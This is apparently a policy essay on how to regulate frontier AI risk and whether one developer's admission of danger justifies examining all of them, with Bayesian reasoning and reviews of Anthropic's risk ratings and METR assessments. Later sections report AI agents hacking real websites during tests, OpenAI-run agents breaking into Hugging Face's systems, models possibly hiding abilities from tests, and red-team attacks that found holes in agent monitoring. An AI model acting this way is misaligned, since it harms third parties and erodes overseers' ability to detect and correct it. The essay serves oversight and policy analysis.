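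Estimates of AI risk therefore rest mostly on judgement. Nuclear estimates do too, to a degree. The NRC's advisers wrote in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". But Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, which reactor parts cannot do. The NRC also left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. An AI regulator that left out deliberate harm for the same reason would be ignoring weapons misuse, cyberattacks and the possibility that a model might work against its developer.

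AI also differs from aviation and nuclear power in who bears the risk. Passengers choose to fly, and an airline with a poor safety record can expect to lose some of them. A nuclear plant's neighbours may have no such choice, but the NRC can calculate the risk to people within a set distance of the plant. A pathogen engineered with AI could kill people anywhere, including those who have never used AI or benefited from it.

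The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would probably transfer to AI better than its numerical limit on probability. A regulator could require a developer to show that no single event, such as a stolen password or a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, could lead to a catastrophe. Nobody would have to estimate a probability. The developer would still have to show that one weakness could not defeat several safeguards at once, which would be difficult if they all relied on similar models.

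### What AI rules and policies require

The EU's Code of Practice allows signatories to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or might soon be, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the signatory to take measures such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then to reassess the risks before proceeding.

Each signatory to the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main dangers, it must explain how it will use its tiers of model capability to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify the result. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed some of the model's abilities or users get around the safeguards. It may express probability and severity in words such as "unlikely" or "moderate", and the Code sets no maximum probability for a disaster.

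The signatory's report to the AI Office must include a detailed justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so officials can examine the reasoning. But a company that chose lenient criteria and then followed them could plausibly claim to have complied. Developers may also skip the Code and show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

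Anthropic applies a version of the risk-benefit test in its risk reports, but its policy gives no method for comparing benefits with risks and does not specify what must happen if the risks outweigh the benefits. The chief executive, who normally makes the final judgement with one other officer, is also responsible for the company's commercial results.

American legislation defines a catastrophe by its size. California's SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, such as an existential threat or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the legal definition to separate compliance documents. A low rating in Anthropic's risk report therefore does not mean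 that an incident on the scale covered by SB 53 is equally unlikely.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The bill would let the government ask a court to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on that scale through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Critics complained that it would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. This partly misreads the threshold, which sets how severe a harm must be before the government can step in, not how many deaths are acceptable. But the critics are right that a technology firm proposed it.

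The word "imminent" may matter more than the number of deaths. The invented system's disaster would kill 20,000 times as many people as the bill's threshold, but a court might not regard a 1% chance over the next year as imminent. Neither the bill nor SB 53 specifies how likely a catastrophe of the specified size must be before the risk is unacceptable. The aviation standard sets limits using both severity and probability.

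### Whether to demand a number

Some critics think developers should have to publish that probability. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger from superhuman AI, but the views are their own. None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, and none had a plan to put numbers on its risk estimates.

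Collman and colleagues object mainly that developers list the dangers they can foresee and then treat the list as if it were complete. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that it is absent. They point out that Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. They argue that poor understanding was a reason for more caution, and that Anthropic could have justified the omission by showing that the risk was below some stated percentage.

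They want each developer to publish its estimates of the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and of how reliable its safeguards are. They also want it to state how much remaining risk it is willing to accept and explain how it arrived at each figure. They ask OpenAI how much risk it would accept "on humanity's behalf". They think companies avoid publishing an honest estimate because it would make further development look reckless. This motive is hard to prove, and they admit that they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes and self-interest. Anthropic has since promised an overall assessment of risk in each report, which meets part of the complaint, but its policy does not require a number.

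A numerical cap may give false confidence if nobody can measure the risk. Nuclear regulators had decades of operating experience and still declined to make their risk figures a condition of a licence. A cap could also distort the estimates, because a developer that may proceed at 0.9% but not at 1.1% has an incentive to arrive at 0.9%, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. Anthropic relies on "strong arguments" instead because it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be needed, but it concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

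These positions are partly compatible, because a developer could publish a risk estimate even if no law turned it into a limit. The estimate could be useful without being precise. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a million deaths ranged from 0.1% to 10%, even the lowest would be a thousand times the NRC's benchmark for a large release, so the experts could still agree that the risk was far above what nuclear regulators aim for. An estimate whose range included the limit would be much less useful.

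Difficulty in measuring a risk is also a poor reason to take it. The EU's Code gives the precautionary principle an important role where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. The NRC left sabotage out of its numerical goals but still intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low.

### A limit for the whole sector

Even an accurate limit can fail if it applies to each developer separately. The EU's Code concerns risks from a signatory's own model. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed its obligations would apply to 5 to 15 companies. If each company accepted a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and these risks were independent, the total yearly risk would be about 2.5% with 5 companies and 7.2% with 15. If society would accept only 1%, every company could stay within its own limit while the sector far exceeded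 society's.

The criteria also differ between companies. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) warns that a model might cross one developer's danger threshold while a similar model stays below another's. It recommends that regulators set common thresholds and require every developer to take the same action when a model crosses one. This would remove the advantage of writing a lenient policy, but the total risk could still rise as more companies entered the field.

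A regulator could set a limit on the sector's total risk and divide it among the developers, much as engineers divide an aircraft's allowed risk among its possible failures. But one manufacturer designs the whole aircraft and can make one part safer to compensate for another. AI developers are competitors and would fight over their shares. A newcomer would also need a share, which the regulator would have to take from the others.

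In 1989 the NRC's advisers proposed the other method, which was to judge the commission's regulations by whether the whole population of plants met the safety goals. An AI regulator could do the same by estimating the total risk from all developers and tightening the common rules whenever that risk was too high. It would not have to work out exactly how much each company contributed, but it would still need a credible estimate of the total.

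No single developer can set such a limit, because it has no authority over the others. Developers might agree on one among themselves, but the public would have no part in the decision. A legislature has a better claim to decide how much danger its citizens should bear, and could leave the technical details to a regulator, as Congress did for nuclear power. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. If national governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence, so that countries don't compete by accepting weaker evidence.

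## Does one developer's admission justify examining all of them?

A government may have the authority to set one limit for every developer, but it still needs a reason to investigate companies that have admitted nothing. Suppose one developer reports that its own systems carry a high risk of catastrophe. One could then argue for a common examination, in which the same examiner reviews every frontier developer at the same time, using the same test.

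1. A developer credibly states that the risk from its systems is high.
2. The causes of that risk are largely shared, because the leading developers have similar capabilities, training methods, safeguards and competitive pressures.
3. The other developers' silence is not evidence that they are safe.
4. If the authorities act against one developer alone, the dangerous activity will move to the others.
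5. Therefore the authorities should examine all of them by the same test.

The conclusion also depends on an examination being worth the effort. A few months of work for some staff is a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so even a modest chance of finding serious danger would justify the work. Shutting the companies down would be far more disruptive and would need much stronger evidence.

### Whether the admission is credible

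Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it believes they add little to the risk from other developers. It has not had to do so far. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated none of the dangers in its August risk report above "low", although two of the four ratings got worse. Misalignment went from "very low" to "low", and the rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests.

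The company used much stronger language when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic also told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. But these warnings describe what could happen, and companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus because investors may sue over a known risk left out. A regulator should give more weight to a risk report that rates a specific danger as high and sets out the evidence.

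An admission that could lose a company customers or its freedom to operate is easier to believe than a reassurance that carries no such risk, but it can still be wrong. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the company had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR's objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions. A company that can rate a risk "very low" on weak evidence could rate one "high" the same way, so an examiner would have to check the admission as well as the rivals that have made none.

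### How much one report reveals about the others

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that the methods every developer uses are unsafe. An honest assessor then tests one developer. The assessor will report a high risk 80% of the time if the methods are unsafe and 10% of the time if they are safe.

Imagine 1,000 industries in this position. The methods are unsafe in 200 of them, and 160 of those produce a report of high risk. The methods are safe in the other 800, and 80 of those produce a false alarm. Of the 240 reports, 160 are correct, which is about 67%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

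P(unsafe, given the report) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

A single report has more than tripled the probability of danger at the first developer and at every other developer that uses the same methods.

The inference weakens as methods differ. Suppose we are unsure whether a rival's methods match the first developer's in the ways that matter for safety. If they match, the rival's chance of being unsafe is 67%. If they don't, the report is irrelevant to the rival and its chance stays at 20%. Averaging the two gives these results:

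| Chance that the rival's methods match | Chance that the rival's methods are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 0% | 20% |

The first developer may also have a problem of its own. Suppose there is a separate 20% chance of one, such as a broken filter, and the assessor detects it just as reliably. Either problem could then explain the report, so the chance that the shared methods are unsafe is only about 45%.

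A regulator therefore needs to know *why* the developer thinks the risk is high. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters was its own mistake and reveals little about OpenAI's filters. Other developers are more likely to share another problem in the August report. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Any developer whose models outgrow its tests will face the same problem. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

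There are good reasons to think that the overlap between developers is large. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, once one laboratory has developed a system, a handful of others can often do the same within months. The developers' safety policies also grew out of the same proposal by METR, so many of them may have copied any blind spot in it. One such blind spot may be the neglect of unforeseen dangers that Collman and colleagues criticised.

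The companies also share competitive pressure, as their clauses about rivals' models suggest. A second article, from Lawfare, describes the competition as a race to the bottom on safety and treats a recent series of resignations from the laboratories as a symptom. None of this proves that the companies behave alike, since one could follow the same policy much more carefully than another.

A silent developer could object that it is more careful than the one that spoke, or that its models are weaker. Either might be true, but the Lawfare article on the lag between developers warns that other Western companies cannot be counted on to match Anthropic's precautions, because those precautions are voluntary. If the company that admits to a high risk is unusually careful, its rivals could be more dangerous than the table suggests.

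A safer rival can show that it is safer by taking the test. Without a test, even competitors would have trouble telling, as Williams and colleagues pointed out. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a more extreme case in the comments on his 2023 essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, in which the leading developers had stopped work because of a serious danger. If another company then claimed to be the one that had solved safety, he expected people to subject its claim to "extreme scrutiny".

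A single report is weak evidence, but that is a better reason to examine a second company than to ignore the first. Suppose a second company uses the same methods. If a second assessor also reports a high risk, the chance that the methods are unsafe rises from 67% to 94%. If the second assessor reports a low risk, the chance falls to 31%. These figures assume that the assessors make their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same flawed test, the second result would add much less evidence.

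### Silence and the cost of candour

A developer's silence is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe developer would probably have spoken up. Suppose again that a developer has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that an unsafe developer would volunteer this 5% of the time, and that a safe one would never raise a false alarm. Silence would then lower the chance that the developer is unsafe only from 20% to 19%. If the honest assessor from the earlier example examined the developer and reported a low risk, the chance would fall to about 5%.

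Developers have several reasons not to volunteer bad news. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that they may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, for fear of damaging their reputations. They can reduce that damage by publishing only summaries, but regulators may still find the practices concerning. A government that ordered a halt after any admission would also put developers under the pressure to find their models safe that Karnofsky described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

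Participants in an online forum discussed what would happen if only one company were frank. One imagined OpenAI announcing a 10% chance that its AI would kill more than a billion people, while Meta continued to dismiss such fears as scaremongering. The participant expected OpenAI to lose a lot of business, because customers would not want to be associated with it when other laboratories sold similar products. In the worst case, regulators would act against OpenAI and treat Meta far more leniently.

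Another participant doubted that candour harmed companies that much. Amodei had put the chance that AI could end civilisation at around 25%, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had taken roughly the dismissive position in the example. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seemed to have suffered much for its leaders' remarks. This is a fair point about customers, who have been tolerant, but it is less reassuring about regulators, because a company's formal finding about its own product is much more useful to them as evidence than an interview. The participants did not cite a case in which a company asked for regulation of its industry and was then the only one regulated.

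A recent investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, comes close. The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then sought testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic had already warned investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus appears to support that prediction. But individuals at other AI companies also received demands, and the agency has promised to send more.

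Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. The two companies may have attracted attention for what they had kept quiet, so this is not a clear case of punished honesty. Still, an executive at a third company could easily conclude that it is safer not to be noticed.

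How much an examination discourages candour depends on what triggers it. Suppose an examination costs a developer $20 million. If the authorities examine only the company that makes an admission, only that company pays, and its lawyers will advise it to write a blander report next time. If one admission leads to an examination of everyone, the company no longer falls behind its rivals, but it still pays $20 million that it could have saved by keeping quiet. Its rivals pay too, which gives them a reason to press it not to speak. An admission adds no cost only if the authorities examine every developer each year, whatever anyone has said.

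One admission can therefore be a good reason to start examining the whole sector, but making examinations depend on admissions would be a poor permanent policy. Silence is weak evidence of safety, and if unsafe developers seldom speak up, a government that waits for an admission may wait too long. Someone who accepts the 20% starting figure in the example has a strong case for an examination before any company admits anything.

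Even regular examinations would leave a frank company exposed to lawsuits and bad publicity. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would protect a developer, evaluator or government body that disclosed a danger before anyone had a remedy for it. They thought that without such protection, people might have strong reasons to suppress what they knew. A sensible safe harbour would cover the disclosure but not the conduct disclosed. Otherwise, a company could escape the consequences of negligence by confessing to it.

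Critics can also change the incentives without a new law. One commenter on Christiano's essay, who had helped draft part of Anthropic's testing method, worried that companies were learning to say and do as little as possible about safety. The commenter proposed that anyone who criticises a company's safety policy should also name the prominent companies that have published none and say that those companies are worse.

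### Whether the danger moves elsewhere

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano warned that pausing large training runs only in the West could drive AI development into laxer jurisdictions. Work should move even more easily between companies in the same country, because customers can switch suppliers and researchers can change jobs without emigrating.

But activity does not always move to rivals at once. If the company that makes the admission has a model no rival can match, restricting that model could delay the danger until one catches up. A delay of several months might be long enough to repair a specific fault. The displacement argument is strongest when several developers have equivalent models ready to sell.

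Examining every developer can be justified even if removing one would not send its customers to the others. In the earlier example of five independent developers with a 2% risk each, removing one still left a sector-wide risk of 7.8%, which would be reason enough to examine the other four. If customers did move, officials would also want to know whether they were moving to a safer company or a more dangerous one, which they could not learn by studying the company the customers had left.

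### Marketing, burdens and regulatory capture

Some people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* finds that the two companies' warnings fit poorly with their conduct. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which it called its most capable public model yet, and both companies were preparing to sell shares.

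If this suspicion is right, an admission is weaker evidence. In the Bayesian example, suppose the company would falsely report a high risk 40% of the time instead of 10%, because the claim is good publicity. The chance that the methods are unsafe then rises only from 20% to 33%. If the company were equally likely to make the claim whether or not it was true, the claim would be no evidence at all. But 33% is still high for a possible catastrophe, and an examiner could find out whether the company was bluffing, so a company that wanted only publicity would be taking a risk by inviting outsiders to check.

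A more serious suspicion is that the company wants rules that will hurt its competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry, or some of the companies, it is supposed to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere about the danger but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require every laboratory to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, so only the other laboratories would have to pay for the change.

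A critic of Christiano's essay made a similar complaint in 2023, arguing that Anthropic had invented its own way of managing risk and ignored more comprehensive methods established in other industries. The critic said that if Anthropic persuaded governments to enforce its method, this would create an impression of safety and help AI companies avoid being held to account.

Companies can capture a standards body without acting in bad faith. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* (2026) examines a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would decide which models count as frontier models. Hassabis wants independent experts on its board instead of laboratory executives, but the laboratories would fund the body and help to build its first tests. A company that helps to write the tests has influenced its own results before testing begins.

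These are strong objections to letting the companies design the examination, but they give no reason to exempt any company from it. A regulator can take an admission seriously without adopting the test the company prefers, just as the police can act on a tip without letting the informant run the investigation. Karpf objects mostly to who would hold the power. He thinks voluntary monitoring fails without government enforcement, and he cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, that the agency could be much more aggressive.

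OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, is also asking for common rules. It wants mandatory national regulation with common testing and independent assessment. This makes it less plausible that Anthropic's request is a plot against OpenAI, though two market leaders could still share an interest in rules that keep newcomers out. Both say they want to protect smaller companies. OpenAI would apply the requirements to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and Anthropic wants regulators to try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

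Careful developers also have a legitimate commercial reason to want their rivals examined. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector. A company with excellent safeguards might lose its customers or its permission to operate because a company with poor ones had an accident.

Equal scrutiny would still burden careful companies. Karnofsky notes that the employees who care most about safety often do much of the work that safety policies create, which can take them away from more urgent problems. A badly designed examination could make this worse. But a careful company should already have much of the evidence. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's risk reports appeared broadly consistent with what large developers are expected to submit under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. An examiner who accepted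 the same documents would add less work. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that developers would not have to start again with every release.

### What equal treatment should mean

Treating developers equally could mean applying the same trigger, test, threshold or outcome to all of them. One company's admission is a stronger argument for some of these than for others.

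Under an equal trigger, the authorities use the same facts to decide whether to examine any company. The problem of candour is a strong reason to use such a trigger, and to base it on facts that a company cannot change by keeping quiet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate companies according to their characteristics, such as their annual spending on AI research or computing power, instead of the characteristics of each model. A company could not escape such a rule by understating what its latest model can do. But the rule might miss a small company that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

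The argument most clearly supports asking every developer the same questions and holding them all to the same standard of evidence. Suppose one company hires the assessor from the Bayesian example, who detects unsafe methods 80% of the time, and its rival hires one who detects them 20% of the time. The rival will tend to look safer even if the two companies are identical. The procedures may still have to differ, because an examiner checking whether an attacker could remove a model's safeguards would need to test a downloadable model differently from one that runs only on its developer's computers.

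The argument less directly supports an equal threshold, meaning that the same level of risk is unacceptable at every company. Its premises concern how dangerous the developers are, and someone could accept those premises but disagree about how much danger the public should tolerate. Still, if one developer could lawfully run a 2% risk while the others had to stay below 1%, work that was too dangerous for the others might move to that developer.

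The argument does not support equal outcomes. Examining developers separately would have little point if the authorities intended to give them all the same order whatever the results. The orders might still be the same, for instance if the examiner found the same serious flaw in every company's methods. Equally dangerous companies could also get different results. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano suggested consistent standards that would identify more than 90% of unsafe cases, and another participant considered that too low. If five developers were all unsafe and a test had a 90% chance of catching each one, with independent errors, there would be a 41% chance that at least one passed.

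Examining every developer does not require officials to delay action against the one that made the admission. If its report reveals an immediate danger, they can restrict its models that day and examine its rivals afterwards.

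## What is known about the risk at each developer

No frontier developer is known to have admitted in a formal report that it is doing something unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic publishes the most complete account of its own risks and has never rated any of them above "low", though METR and others have found reasons to doubt some of those ratings. Outsiders know less about OpenAI, and much less about Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers. Comparisons of the companies' risks therefore partly reflect how much each company has disclosed.

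### Anthropic's ratings

In February, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated each danger in words. By August, it had stronger models and was less confident.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI (later "misalignment") | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low" |
| Automated research | "Very low" | "Low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Worse than in February, at most "low" |
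| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | At most "low" |

The August column combines reports from Axios, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The blog post listed automated research as unchanged at "low", but Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February, so three of the four ratings got worse.

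These are words rather than probabilities, but Anthropic did explain how large a harm it had in mind. In February it prioritized forms of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from a hypothetical 4% to 6%. Anthropic also concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do work that may benefit the public.

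Karnofsky said in February that Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with high-risk systems. By the company's own ratings, that is still true, so it has not had to use the clause that lets it justify a high industry-wide risk partly by pointing to its competitors.

Anthropic used stronger language in June, when its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, warned that the company's path could eventually leave humans unable to control AI systems. The institute argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That warning was about later systems, while the August rating for misalignment covers only models that existed by July 15.

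### The case for a low misalignment risk

Anthropic reached that rating through a chain of claims, which Mowshowitz went through one by one. Anthropic first claims that its models probably cannot do much in secret, because in tests they are bad at reasoning without writing it down and bad at hiding what they do. It then divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that would show up almost everywhere, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular circumstances. It expects little catastrophic harm from the known kinds and thinks a severe, widespread kind would probably have been noticed by now. It is less sure about misalignment that depends on circumstances, but expects its monitoring to catch most of that misalignment, since a model planning something catastrophic would have to think about it at length and would probably give itself away at least once.

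Together, these claims imply a "very low" risk. Anthropic instead rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain of the claims, and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic concedes that many of its later claims would fail if its first claim, that its models have no strong hidden abilities, were false. Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with such abilities might recognise a test and hide them.

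His better objection is about Anthropic's monitoring, which has a track record. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI, described below, prompted it to review its records. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would miss a model trying to escape, since that would presumably set off different alarms. But Anthropic overlooked real break-ins during its own tests, so it can't rely much on the argument that it would have noticed an escape attempt.

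Anthropic disclosed other mistakes in the same report. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and unrestricted, and exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. The last of these could weaken the whole case, because a model whose reasoning is graded may learn to write what graders reward, and the people who monitor that reasoning will then learn less from it.

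In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work. On April 7 Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the update to make clear that its red-teaming, or simulated attack, had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought the company had mostly represented its evidence clearly, though METR's complaints about automated research were more serious.

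### The missing weapons filters

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025 but did not apply the classifiers to its contractors' chats until April 2026, eleven months later.

Contractors are a smaller group than the general public, and more is known about them, so the gap may have caused little danger. It matters more as evidence of how reliable the ratings are. In February Anthropic listed real-time classifiers first among the protections for its strongest model and rated the danger from known weapons "very low but not negligible". By then the classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months, and the people who wrote the rating did not know. An outside reviewer who read only the February report could not have found the error either.

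### Automated research at Anthropic

METR has disagreed with Anthropic most persistently about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the February rating of "very low" rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Two weeks before adopting its new policy, Anthropic had admitted that confidently ruling out its old threshold for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

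In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR saw. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". This criticism was fair because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and readers of the public version would have thought the company was some way short of a threshold it might already have crossed.

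METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

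The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The past year therefore brought as much progress as about 23 months at the old rate, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than its rivals' models. METR concluded that a doubling on well-specified tasks was likely, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

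According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed, with much less confidence, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's threshold requires both a doubling and a plausible link to automation, so these estimates put the company very close to it or just past it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic stated in its securities filing that it had met the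 threshold.

Cotra reasons that if progress doubles, what each researcher can do must have increased by much more. A model's capability depends on both how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the methods use it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three to bring the total to four, so they must improve three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a standard economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress without more computing power would take nine times as much labour.

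Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then settles on about ten because researchers who move faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The similarity between the two figures is suggestive, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people don't judge their own productivity reliably.

If better models make researchers faster still, each improvement could speed up the next. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and Lorica warns that it may not carry over to messier work.

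In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) was less surprised by the acceleration than many of his readers. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the explanation may be that outsiders see only released models. Data from those models alone could look like one large jump followed by progress at the usual pace, but data from internal models made the acceleration visible.

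The evidence on Anthropic's internal models is mixed, however. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the internal model in the August report scored 62.8%, against 50.3% and 54.8% for two earlier models. But on the combined index it was ahead by only about a month's progress. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it formed that view in September, with less access than it had for its later assessment.

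METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and left researchers at both organisations uncertain. The redacted material is therefore probably not a single decisive measurement.

The threshold describes what AI can do for Anthropic's research, so the company can meet it and still conclude that its safeguards keep the danger low. It must give a new rating in its next risk report, which is due by mid-February 2027 on its schedule of one report every three to six months.

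### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most serious known failure happened in 2026, when AI agents it was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In his review of Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz attributes the break-in to a series of failures inside OpenAI. He thinks most of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. The harm included damage to OpenAI's own training process and therefore, in effect, to safety research.

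The incident is hard to fit into developers' categories. An agent that does damage while pursuing another goal could fall outside Anthropic's August definition of misalignment, which focuses on intentional harm. The incident is also evidence that an AI system can cause harm outside a company without any attacker asking it to, though the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

METR briefly and independently investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on September 30 about the incident and similar patterns across the industry. In October METR published the results of another exercise. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities, much as METR had at Anthropic.

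OpenAI has also published figures on automation, but they measure something different from METR's estimate. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These shares of completed tasks do not measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, but they do show the same kind of work moving from people to machines.

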